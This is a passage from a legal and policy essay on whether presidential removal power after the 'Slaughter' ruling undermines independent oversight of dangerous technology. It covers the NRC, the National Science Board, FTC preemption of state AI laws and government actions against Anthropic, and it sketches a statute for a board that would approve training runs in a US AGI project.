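The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the nearest existing model for a board that licenses a dangerous technology. It approves commercial reactors and enforces safety rules. Congress set it up in 1975 to separate those jobs from the promotion of nuclear power, which is now the Energy Department's responsibility.

In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and set 18-month deadlines for reviewing reactor designs. On June 13 the White House emailed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair, to tell him his position was terminated. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026).

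The email firing Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) member Hanson gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman later said that organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction," Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reported. Three Democratic senators objected that the law allowed removal only for cause (Murray, Whitehouse and Heinrich, *Murray, Whitehouse, Heinrich Statement on Trump Firing NRC Commissioner Hanson*). Hanson called the firing illegal but did not challenge it, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026).

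The White House and the Energy Department gained influence over the agency even though firing Hanson did not give the president's party a majority. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, resigned that summer, leaving two Democrats and one Republican for four months, until December.

*How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) describes how the NRC came under White House control. The NRC now sends draft rules to the White House budget office, and it said that the president decides if the two cannot agree. Commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but it went to the White House in July and was still there the following February. An Energy Department lawyer, Seth Cohen, joined the committee steering the NRC's overhaul. At a West Wing meeting before Caputo resigned, Trump's personnel director made clear that the energy secretary was in charge, according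 to three people with knowledge of the meeting.

At a meeting in Idaho that summer, Cohen more bluntly told Energy Department officials to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do," according to records that ProPublica reviewed. By September one commissioner had been dismissed, and the two Democrats who made up the commission's majority told a Senate committee that Trump might fire them too at any time if they crossed him, including over safety rules.

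The NRC also lost expertise. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that 510 employees had left in 16 months and 59 had joined (Bloomberg Government, *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work*, 2026). The agency had about 2,800 employees at the start of that period. Some who stayed told ProPublica that colleagues now hesitate to raise concerns that the industry or the White House might dislike.

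Supporters of the changes have a reasonable case. Both parties had wanted faster licensing, and President Biden signed a law in 2024 directing the NRC not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. Many NRC rules are designed for very large reactors, so a required fence height may make little sense for a small reactor buried in the ground. In March 2026 the commission finished a new licensing rule for advanced reactors 21 months ahead of the legal deadline. It has five members again, including two Democrats. Its new chair, Ho Nieh, rejected claims of White House interference at a House hearing in April, according to E&E News' *‘Not under attack’*.

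Faster licensing is not evidence of lower safety, and it may be years before anyone can compare accident records. An official who works on reactor licensing told ProPublica that it was hard to know whether the changes were removing needless steps or reducing public safety. Outsiders have even less information, because the public now sees a draft rule only after the White House has agreed to it.

Hanson's dismissal and nearly all of these changes came a year before *Slaughter*. The ruling matters more for the next commissioner who considers resisting, because Hanson had a legal argument that he chose not to use, while a successor would probably have none. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) concludes that the NRC is now a "normal" executive agency, with no exception for nuclear safety.

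### The National Science Board

On April 24, 2026, the White House dismissed all 22 sitting members of the National Science Board by email. The board sets policy for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research. It also approves the foundation's largest projects and reports to Congress and the president on the state of American science. Its members are part-time experts who serve staggered six-year terms.

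The dispute over how independent such a board should be began before the NSF existed. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's science adviser, proposed letting a board of scientists choose the foundation's director. President Truman vetoed a bill along those lines in 1947. Under the 1950 compromise, which Wagner and Olds recount in The Conversation, the president appointed both the director and the board, and the board's long terms were meant to keep it from changing with each administration. Congress never added a clause limiting removal.

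The White House initially gave no reason for the firings, then cited *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that patent judges whom the Senate had not confirmed could not make final decisions without review by a confirmed official. Board members have not needed Senate confirmation since 2011, so the White House argued that they might be exercising powers that the Constitution reserves for confirmed officers.

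The question is a fair one for a board that approves spending, but firing the members does not resolve it, because the next board would have the same defect until Congress changed the statute. In *Arthrex*, the Court changed the patent judges' powers but left them in their jobs. *Administration Explains National Science Board Firing as Criticism Grows* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Julia Phillips, one of the dismissed members, said the board already knew of the ruling and had been presenting its positions as recommendations. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, pointed out that Trump had appointed a third of the people he fired.

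The committee's Republican chair, Brian Babin, offered a simpler defense of the firings, saying that every president expects advisers to serve in line with the administration's priorities (*All 22 National Science Board Members Removed*, The California Tech, 2026). In *Who Should Decide How to Use Taxpayer Dollars to Fund Scientific Research?* (2026), Mills worries about the effect on research but advises critics against simply demanding that the old members return. Mills thinks the firings exposed a real conflict between democratic accountability and scientific independence, and that Congress now has a chance to strike a new balance.

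By May 17 the White House had not said when it would appoint replacements. The foundation has also had no confirmed director since April 2025. In November 2026 a Senate committee chair canceled the vote on Trump's nominee, and the acting head plans to leave at the end of the year, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026).

*Slaughter* leaves Congress some room to protect members of bodies that only study a subject and report on it from removal. That might include a board of AI experts, but Congress would have to write the protection into the statute. The president dismissed every member of the National Science Board in an afternoon, despite their eminence, their long terms and 75 years of custom.

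### The FTC and state AI laws

Within days of the *Slaughter* decision, the FTC released an AI Policy Statement. In it, the commission claimed that the FTC Act could displace, or preempt, certain state AI laws, but acknowledged that the Act "does not expressly preempt state law."

The commission relies on implied preemption, the rule that a state law gives way when it conflicts with a federal one. It argues that if a state made a developer change its model's accurate answers to avoid a discriminatory result, the changed answers would mislead customers, so the developer could not obey the state without breaking the FTC Act's ban on deception.

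Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, doubts that this argument will persuade judges. The Supreme Court has held that agencies have no special authority to declare state law preempted unless Congress gives it to them. Congress also provided that remedies under the FTC Act add to state remedies rather than replace them. The FTC itself has usually treated federal consumer protection as a minimum that states may exceed. The argument also fits some AI laws much worse than others, because a law that only requires a developer to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor does not change the model's outputs.

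The statement closely follows the White House's AI agenda. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration called for a more uniform national approach, and officials argue that a patchwork of state rules threatens innovation and American competitiveness. Another Trump order, against "woke AI" in the federal government, is similarly aimed at ideology altering what models produce. The FTC has also deleted guidance warning companies about exaggerated AI claims and unfair uses of AI.

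Branch sees the statement as an early sign of how *Slaughter* will change the commission, because members who can lose their jobs have more reason to adopt the president's priorities. That prediction is plausible, but the ruling doesn't explain this statement well. In December 2025, more than six months before the decision, Trump signed an executive order telling the FTC's chair to issue a policy statement on the same theory of preemption. That month the commission also canceled a 2024 settlement with Rytr, an AI writing service, and cited the AI Action Plan as a reason.

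By then, the commission had only Republican members. A clear effect of the firings was the loss of a dissent that state attorneys general could have used in court.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In late February 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms that would have let the Defense Department use its models for any lawful purpose. The company wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to foreign companies. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Trump told the rest of the government to stop using Anthropic's products.

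The department argued that elected leaders and commanders, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. That is a good reason to insist on a contract term, or to buy from someone else if the supplier refuses, but a much weaker reason to threaten the supplier's business with other customers.

In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked the measures. She noted that the department could have just stopped using Anthropic's models, and found that the government had probably punished the company for publicly criticizing it. The department had made a parallel designation under a different statute, and in April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend that one while considering Anthropic's challenge.

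Hegseth never had protection from removal, and the president agreed with him, so *Slaughter* would have changed nothing here. Anthropic defended itself by suing, since it had the money to do so and a public record of the government's hostility to show the judge. A smaller developer might have accepted the contract instead.

### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, after two months of limited release and government briefings. Three days later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals worldwide. The order did not mention American users, but in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the models entirely. It restored them on July 1.

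The government was worried about security. Wilf-Townsend, who criticizes the order, accepts that officials have clear reasons for concern about the wide release of tools that could increase cyberattacks. Export controls also work quickly, which helps if a dangerous model is already in use.

According to Anthropic, however, the directive did not explain the concern behind it. Within days, a large group of cybersecurity experts argued that the government had no compelling justification and was making it harder to defend computer systems. Wilf-Townsend adds that Lutnick acted without published standards and apparently against only one company, even though its competitors may have had similar models.

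Secrecy may have been necessary, since describing a dangerous capability can help people exploit it. But it would also hide a bad decision, because nobody outside the government and the company could tell whether Lutnick had stopped a serious threat, made an honest mistake or continued a quarrel that began at the Defense Department. The timing makes the last possibility hard to dismiss but does not prove it.

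### Voluntary commitments

That June, Trump also signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Early access would give officials a chance to find dangerous capabilities before the public can use them. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

The framework is voluntary to the extent that a developer can decline to take part without consequences. The Commerce Department had just shown that it could take a model off the market, and OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a Lawfare analysis, concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. Unlike the licensing that Congress has debated, it has no statute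 setting out what a model must do to pass or how a developer can appeal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on September 29, 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to check those controls against.

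An accord can bring auditors into companies much faster than Congress has managed to. But the commitments are voluntary, and the White House can extend a deadline for one company and publicly shame another for missing it. A later president could also drop the arrangement without a vote or a public comment period.

The government's AI testers are also subject to presidential control. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

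### Would a protected commission have acted differently?

Most of the officials who made the decisions about AI were never independent, so their conduct shows how a president's appointees use broad powers over AI companies but not what effect the loss of removal protection had. The FTC and the NRC are a better test of that effect, though Trump had already fired commissioners at both before the Court changed the law.

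An episode from Trump's first term suggests what protection from removal could do. In 2017 his energy secretary, Rick Perry, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to approve higher payments for coal and nuclear plants. The five commissioners, four of them Trump appointees, unanimously rejected the plan in January 2018 and kept their seats. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor, recalls this resistance in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) and strongly doubts that it would happen again.

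The commissioners may have had other reasons to reject Perry's plan, which had little evidence behind it and would probably have lost in court. Still, they could refuse the president who had chosen them without expecting to be fired. The NRC's Democrats lacked that confidence in September 2025, even though their statute still contained the same kind of limit on removal.

An independent AI commission would have had no say over either of the government's moves against Anthropic, because Hegseth used a procurement power and Lutnick used export controls. Creating a commission would leave both powers in place, however well Congress protected its members from removal. If the commissioners refused to block a model, the president could ask the commerce secretary to do it. To prevent that, Congress would have to limit the powers, perhaps by requiring the secretary to give a court the reasons for an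 order within days.

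## Could an independent board run a US AGI project?

In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government program to build AGI, which The Washington Times (2024) reported was modeled on the Manhattan Project. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which requires suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others, according to *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, a commentary on the recommendation. Both steps would increase the president's power over AI without limiting what a president did with the finished system.

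Congress has not created such a program. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that in June 2026 Trump was open to another kind of public control, partial government ownership of AI companies. Under that arrangement, officials would decide how to use the government's shares, and the president could presumably fire them.

### A board with authority over training

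*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for putting a board over a US AGI project, though it takes no position on whether the government should start one. Under the plan, Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts. The project would need the board's approval before training a large model at a new level of computing power, using a new model in its own research, or giving a model access to more systems or data.

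Before each step, the technical staff would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for the proposed use. The board would need a supermajority to approve steps that might be irreversible, and a simple majority for lesser matters such as changes to reporting rules. Each model would pass at least four checkpoints: before its main training run, after that run, before any use inside the project, and whenever it received new permissions.

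A training run would need the board's approval to start but would be easier to stop. Any member of the technical staff could halt it at once, though longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order an immediate halt, even if the board had approved the run.

Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety and leave strategy to others. The board could block a model's training but would not decide how to use the model against a rival country or what to offer that country in negotiations. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that safety and strategy are hard to separate clearly, because fear of falling behind could affect how much risk a board accepts.

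The plan models its appointment process on those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates members of both, and the Senate confirms them. The Energy Department must respond to the safety board's recommendations but can reject them, whereas the AGI board's decisions would be binding.

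The plan describes how board members would be appointed but not how a president could remove them. That omission was less serious in September 2025, when *Humphrey's Executor* was still in force. After *Slaughter*, a president who could fire the members could try to control the decisions to start and to stop.

A president might also start the project without Congress. The Defense Production Act lets the executive branch compel companies to accept contracts for national defense. A president might use it to reserve so much computing power that no company could train a frontier model independently. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers dispute whether the act allows this. If it does, the project might have no statute of its own and no board.

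### How a project differs from a regulator

A regulator decides what someone else may do. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refuses a license, the power company can sue, lobby Congress or complain to the press. But in a US AGI project, the engineers would work for the government or under contract to it, and the officials asking the board for approval would answer to the same president who could fire the board's members.

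The government would also operate the system. A reactor license covers a machine with one main purpose, but a general-purpose AI model can do a different job with each instruction. A board that approved a model for chip research would depend on the project's staff to learn whether anyone had also used it for surveillance. Because much of the work would be secret, customers, competitors and journalists would be unlikely to notice anything the board missed.

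The Supreme Court would very probably treat approving the government's own training runs as executing the law. Roberts described executive power in *Slaughter* as carrying out Congress's commands against private parties, which might seem to help a board that gives orders only to a government project. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court said that the comptroller general, an official of Congress, would be executing the law by deciding how much to cut from federal programs, even though his orders went to the president.

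### The commander-in-chief argument

Article II makes the president "Commander in Chief of the Army and Navy." If an AGI project had military uses, a president could argue that Congress may not let a board limit the commander in chief's control over a weapon.

However, Article I lets Congress raise armies, pay for them and make rules for them. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1952 that Congress cannot take command away from a president, but that "only Congress can provide him an army or navy to command." In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court said that a president may not disregard limits that Congress has properly set under its own war powers.

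Congress has used those powers to restrict weapons. In 1992 it suspended nuclear tests for nine months and limited later ones. President George H. W. Bush objected but signed the bill. From 1993 to 2003, another law banned research that could lead to production of a new low-yield nuclear weapon. Congress could therefore probably forbid a government project from training models above a certain size, or refuse to fund that training.

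Giving the decision to a board is riskier, because Congress would then be choosing which executive officials decide. Congress did something similar in 1867, during its struggle with President Andrew Johnson over Reconstruction. A rider on an army funding bill required Johnson to issue military orders through the commanding general, Ulysses Grant, and barred him from removing Grant without the Senate's approval. Johnson signed the bill but protested that the rider took away his powers as commander in chief. The Supreme Court never ruled on the rider. David Barron and Martin Lederman (2008), whose history of these disputes generally favors Congress, still conclude that Congress cannot give ultimate command to anyone other than the president.

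The project's place within the government would matter too. Even Justice Kagan, dissenting in *Seila Law*, accepted that presidents must be able to fire their close military advisers. A board inside the Defense Department might lose the votes of the justices most willing to protect its members from removal.

The president's argument is stronger the closer a model is to combat. Approving a training run resembles approving a missile design, and Congress regulates weapons programs in detail. Letting a finished model direct drones in a battle is military command. Connecting a model to a military network falls in between, because it is both a safety and an operational decision. A statute would have a better chance in court if it left combat to the president and limited the board to training, security and the permissions a model has inside the project.

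### Whether a president should command it

Supporters of presidential command can point to nuclear weapons. An intercontinental missile can arrive in about half an hour, which leaves no time for a board to meet and vote. A president also has to negotiate with other governments, and could not credibly offer to share or pause AGI development if a board might refuse to cooperate. Unlike the president, the board would not be elected. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a board with this much authority could also concentrate power.

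The need for speed is a good reason for one person to command a weapon in an emergency, but a weaker reason to let one person approve a training run that lasts weeks or months. Delay would still be a disadvantage if a rival were close behind. If the United States led by 90 days and the board took ten days at each of the four checkpoints, the reviews would use up 40 days of that lead, unless the staff could do other useful work in the meantime.

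The argument against presidential command is stronger for AGI than it was for nuclear weapons. A president has little use for a nuclear weapon against domestic opponents, but an AGI system could search their messages, look for grounds to prosecute them and help plan how to keep the president in power. The president would both give these orders and benefit from them. A board that could only withhold approval would be much less dangerous, because it could not order an attack or a search.

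Those considerations favor dividing the decisions between the president and the board. The board would decide in advance which systems should exist and what they could access, and the president could command an approved system in an emergency. But this division would fail if the president could replace the board whenever it refused approval.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress has put a civilian board in charge of a strategic weapon before. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred the atomic bomb program from the army to a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

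The comparison has limits, and Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In 1946 the government already owned the bombs and the plants that made their fuel, whereas private companies own today's frontier models. The AEC is still the closest precedent for the legal structure, because it built and operated dangerous technology as well as regulating it.

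#### What the act provided

The AEC had five members with staggered five-year terms, and three made a quorum. The act allowed their removal on the same three grounds as the FTC's statute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, has a removal clause in the same words, according to the U.S. Code.

The act put the president in charge of weapons. The commission could make bombs only with the president's "express consent and direction," renewed at least once a year. The president also decided how much bomb fuel to produce each year and could order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The commissioners had secure jobs, but they could not refuse such an order. If the military objected to a commission action, the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy could take the dispute to the president, whose decision was final.

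#### How independent the commission was

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That autumn the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners also opposed it. On January 31, 1950, after a meeting that lasted about seven minutes, Truman ordered the work to go ahead, which he could do without firing anyone.

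President Eisenhower overrode the commission in 1954 on a matter much less related to weapons. He wanted the AEC to sign a contract with a private group, Dixon-Yates, for electricity in the Tennessee Valley. Three of the five commissioners opposed the plan, but the AEC went ahead after the White House budget office relayed the president's instructions. The removal clause did not stop Eisenhower, because the commissioners obeyed him.

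The commission kept physical custody of the bombs for several years. When military leaders asked for them in July 1948, Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. But civilian custody depended on his support, and in April 1951, during the Korean War, he transferred nine bomb cores to the air force.

The act let the AEC itself decide who could see its nuclear secrets, after an FBI investigation of each person. An AI board would have less control over its information if it relied on security clearances that a president could revoke.

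Congress also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed," and the committee could issue subpoenas and hire its own experts. This gave Congress the knowledge to challenge the executive branch, but members did not necessarily want more caution. The committee's chair, Senator Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. The Center for American Progress proposes a similar arrangement in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, out of concern about AI that automates AI research.

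In 1946, Congress could at least try to separate nuclear weapons from nuclear power. Separating military from civilian uses would be harder with AGI, because the same model could design medicines and plan cyberattacks. If a new statute copied the AEC's exception for weapons, a president could describe nearly any training run as military and take the decision away from the board.

### An example statute

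Suppose Congress put the project outside the Defense Department and wrote these clauses:

1. The board has seven members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent to seven-year terms. The president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.
2. No more than four members may belong to one party.
3. The project may not start a training run above 10^27 computing operations, or give a model new permissions, without the board's approval.
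4. Five members make a quorum.
5. Approval takes five votes.
6. The board reports to Congress every three months, and within two days of a refusal or a firing.
7. The Treasury pays the board a fixed amount each October.
8. The project's authority and money expire after two years unless Congress renews them.

#### Terms and party balance

The removal protection in the first clause would almost certainly fail. In *Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress may not "saddle" a president with subordinates "with whom he cannot work." The seven-year terms would remain, but only as a limit on how long members could serve without reappointment.

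Congress could try to discourage firings by ending the project's funding if a court strikes down the board members' protection from removal. A president who wanted AGI would then have a reason not to fire them. But a court might see the provision as a penalty for using a constitutional power. The provision also wouldn't stop a president from getting the same result by threatening members in private.

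A milder clause could require the president to notify Congress before firing a board member. The law already requires 30 days' notice, with reasons, before the president removes an inspector general, a watchdog inside a federal agency. Trump fired about 17 of them without notice in January 2025. That September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate those who sued, because he could give notice and fire them again a month later. A month might be long enough for an AGI board to warn Congress, but the clause would not give its members lasting protection.

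Party-balance requirements raise a separate constitutional problem. Courts and most scholars have long assumed that they are valid, according to *Partisan Balance Requirements in the Age of New Formalism* (2015). But the Justice Department under the first President Bush argued that Congress's only check on the choice of principal officers is the Senate's power to reject them. The department's lawyers revised that position under President Clinton, the paper reports.

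Even a valid party cap would not keep minority-party members in office. Piper counted 16 Democrats whom Trump had fired from 11 party-balanced bodies that lacked for-cause protection. The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Broke Independent Agencies* calls the caps a "practical dead letter" after *Slaughter*. But the cap can still matter when a president has to replace a minority-party member.

#### Binding approval

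The approval requirement has a better chance of surviving because it doesn't depend on protecting anyone from removal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. Congress could defend the approval requirement as another such procedure, carried out by officials the president can replace.

A president could argue that board members are using the president's power and so cannot use it to overrule the president. This argument would be stronger against a board blocking a military operation than against one reviewing a training run. *Slaughter* did not decide whether a president may personally make a decision that a statute assigns to someone else, so the approval clause could fail, although the Court has not yet rejected one like it.

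The computing threshold is also vulnerable because a fixed number, though harder to reinterpret than a phrase such as "dangerous model," goes out of date. If better methods made training four times as efficient, a run of 2.5 × 10^26 operations could produce a model that once required 10^27, and the project would not need approval. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers to measure "effective compute," which accounts for such improvements. The board should calculate this itself, since the project's managers would have an incentive to keep the number low.

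#### Quorum and the default rule

If the president fired three of the seven members, the remaining four could not make a quorum, and the project would have to halt under the approval clause. If Congress had instead let training proceed unless the board vetoed it, the same firings would let training continue without supervision.

A president who wanted to move quickly would therefore prefer a veto rule, since under the approval rule firing members would delay the project. In the Bulwark article, the law professor Todd Phillips proposes a quorum that also requires members of both parties. He calls this a "speed-bump" because a president could fire the minority members, but the agency could not act until the Senate confirmed replacements. For the AGI project, this would work only if training could not proceed without a decision from the board.

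The quorum of five makes no difference to approvals, which already need five votes. It would mainly restrict the board's other work, because after three firings the remaining members could not order a halt or demand documents. Congress should let two or three members do those things and require the quorum of five only for decisions that let the project go further.

Congress also needs to write these rules into the statute. Bednar and Phillips's *Commission Quorums* (2026) found that almost half of the 76 commissions it examined had no quorum or voting rules in their founding statutes. The traditional common-law rule is that a majority of members makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides. Under that rule, four members of a seven-member board could meet, and three of them could approve a training run.

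Some agencies have adopted looser rules. The FTC counts only sitting commissioners who are able to take part, so it can act with two. *Quorum Losses at Federal Commissions* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that under the common law, a body needs explicit permission to set its own quorum. Bednar and Phillips found, however, that courts have applied the common law to agencies inconsistently. The AGI statute should therefore forbid the board from lowering its own quorum or delegating approvals to one member.

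Even a clear rule can take years to enforce. From January 2008 the National Labor Relations Board had only two of its five members. They decided nearly 600 cases under authority the board had delegated before it lost its quorum. In June 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the two had lacked the power to do so. An AGI project could complete several training runs in those two and a half years.

A strict quorum rule can also stop work that Congress wants done. The Merit Systems Protection Board had no quorum from 2017 to 2022 because the Senate was slow to confirm nominees from both Trump and Biden. If an AGI project faced a similar delay during a crisis with China, Congress would be under great pressure to let the president proceed alone. An emergency exception might be necessary, but Congress would have to limit its duration and scope.

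Bednar and Phillips suggest that if emptying a board by firing its members makes it impossible to carry out a statute, the president may be violating the constitutional duty to execute the law faithfully. A judge who accepted this argument would have to decide when an otherwise lawful firing becomes unlawful because of its effect. *Slaughter* makes the argument difficult, and a president could answer it by promptly nominating replacements.

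#### Five votes or two-thirds of the members

A two-thirds requirement and a five-vote requirement work very differently once a president starts firing members of a seven-member board. When the board is full, both require five votes, since two-thirds of seven is about 4.7.

Suppose four members of a seven-member board favor a training run and three oppose it. The vote fails whether approval requires five votes or two-thirds of the members in office. Under the two-thirds rule, the president can fire one opponent and get the run approved immediately, because four of the remaining six members is exactly two-thirds. If approval requires five votes, firing opponents doesn't help until the Senate confirms a replacement who will vote yes.

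More generally, let *s* be the number of supporters on a seven-member board and *d* the number of opponents the president fires. The supporters satisfy the two-thirds rule when *s* ≥ ⅔(7 − *d*), or equivalently *d* ≥ 7 − 1.5*s*. A fixed quorum makes this harder by limiting how small the board can become. The table assumes that the remaining members don't change their votes.

| Members in favor | Five votes required | Two-thirds of sitting members, with a quorum of five | Two-thirds of sitting members, with no minimum quorum |
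|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Fire one, confirm one | Fire one | Fire one |
| Three | Fire two, confirm two | Fire two, confirm one | Fire three |
| Two | Fire three, confirm three | Fire three, confirm two | Fire four |
| One | Fire four, confirm four | Fire four, confirm three | Fire six |

Without a quorum, a president who had one ally on the board could fire everyone else and have the ally approve the run alone. The five-vote rule prevents this. It also gives the minority party some influence on a full board, because the four majority members need a fifth vote. But three members could block every run, whether for good reasons or to embarrass a president.

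The Senate would have to confirm new board members, which could take weeks if the president's allies controlled it, but a hostile Senate could leave the seats empty for years. The president could try to fill them during a Senate recess, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that a recess of less than ten days is normally too short, and senators can prevent longer ones by holding brief sessions every few days.

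If the president fired two members and one of the others gave in for fear of being fired too, the president would need one fewer confirmation. Under any voting rule, the vote of a member persuaded by the safety case counts the same as the vote of one who wants to keep the job.

#### Reports to Congress

Congress could learn from reports that a president had fired the people who opposed a training run, though the reports would not stop the run. For reports to be useful in that situation, the statute should let any board member send one, including a dissent, without the chair's approval.

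The Justice Department might object to some reporting rules. Eddington explains that the department's April 2026 opinion against the Presidential Records Act rejects standing demands for information from the president and close White House staff, but accepts requests tied to a specific legislative need. The opinion distinguishes the presidency from agencies that Congress creates. In 1996 the department also concluded that Congress could not install an inspector general inside the president's executive office. Congress would be safer putting the reporting duty on the board and the project, and keeping both out of the White House.

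Secret reports are also of little use to legislators who cannot get expert help. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, learned about a secret surveillance program at a briefing for a few congressional leaders. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not properly evaluate the program because he was not allowed to consult his staff. A committee overseeing AGI would need its own experts with security clearances.

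Speed could also matter. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a government alert system, set up in 1959, that sends urgent intelligence to the president and other officials at the same time. In its first year, the system cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. If Congress added its own committee to the recipients, the White House could not quietly hold back a warning.

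#### Money and the expiry date

Automatic funding for staff and computers would prevent a president from cutting off the board's money by requesting none for it. Congress can fund a board this way, since the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's permanent funding, 7–2, in 2024. But a president could still replace the members who decided how to spend the money.

If Congress gave the project permanent authority, a president could block any repeal by vetoing it, with the support of only 34 senators. If the authority expired after two years, the president would need majorities in both houses to renew it, and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Article I of the Constitution provides a precedent for this time limit, since it forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time.

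Legislatures often renew powers that are due to expire. Congress extended the surveillance power known as Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024, despite repeated objections about privacy. An AGI project would have similar advantages, because legislators might fear a rival's progress and officials could say that the best evidence for renewal was secret.

An expiry date also controls future models better than existing ones. Training a new frontier model takes a great deal of money and computing power, but the government could keep running a finished model for much less. To stop a president from using the AGI after the funding ends, the statute would also have to end the authority to operate the project's models and require officials to secure or delete the weights.

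### Who could enforce the clauses

A clause binds a president most reliably when the next step requires action by someone the president cannot fire. For example, new board members need the Senate's consent, and more money needs a vote in Congress. A clause that only directs executive officials to act is weaker, because the president can replace them.

| Clause | Effect on the president | Who has to enforce it |
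|---|---|---|
| Removal only for cause | Almost certainly none | Courts, which would probably refuse |
| Party balance | Limits the choice of replacements | The Senate |
| Approval before training | Delays a run until the board agrees | A court, if the project proceeds anyway |
| Quorum of five | Delays action after three firings | The Senate, and a court if the board ignores the rule |
| Five votes | Delays a run until five members agree | The Senate, and a court if the board ignores the rule |
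| Reports | Warns Congress but stops nothing | Congress |
| Separate funding | Makes it harder to starve the board | A court, if officials withhold the money |
| Expiry date | Binds if Congress refuses to renew | Congress, and a court if spending continues |

A president might ignore the approval clause and tell the project to start training. The staff and contractors would then be the first to decide whether to comply. The Antideficiency Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for federal officials to knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided. Congress could make the act apply by stating that no money is available for an unapproved run. But the Justice Department is not known to have prosecuted anyone under the act, and a president could pardon the officials. Contractors might be more cautious, since they could do the work and never get paid.

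Finding someone with the right to sue is hard. A fired board member would probably have no claim, because the firing was lawful. In 1997 the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by six current and former members of Congress who said a law had weakened their votes, even though the law expressly allowed members to sue. A suit by a whole chamber might do better. In April 2019 the House challenged Trump's use of military money for a border wall that Congress had declined to fund fully. The D.C. Circuit ruled in September 2020 that the House could sue, but the Supreme Court later threw out that ruling because a new president had stopped the construction.

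When the House sued over the president's border wall, it took 17 months just to get a ruling that it could sue. If the suit had been over a president's project to train an AGI model, the model could have been in use for a year by the time of that ruling.

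## Oversight placed outside the executive branch

The board in that example statute would belong to the executive branch, so a president could replace its members. Congress could instead give some of the oversight to people the president cannot fire. They could work for Congress, the courts, a chartered corporation, private testing firms or an international body.

*Slaughter* leaves limited room for oversight outside the executive branch. Agencies that help Congress with its own work may be independent, but the U.S. Supreme Court said Congress may not "foist those agencies upon the President." A body outside the executive branch can often find out what a developer is doing, but it usually needs the executive or a judge to make the developer stop.

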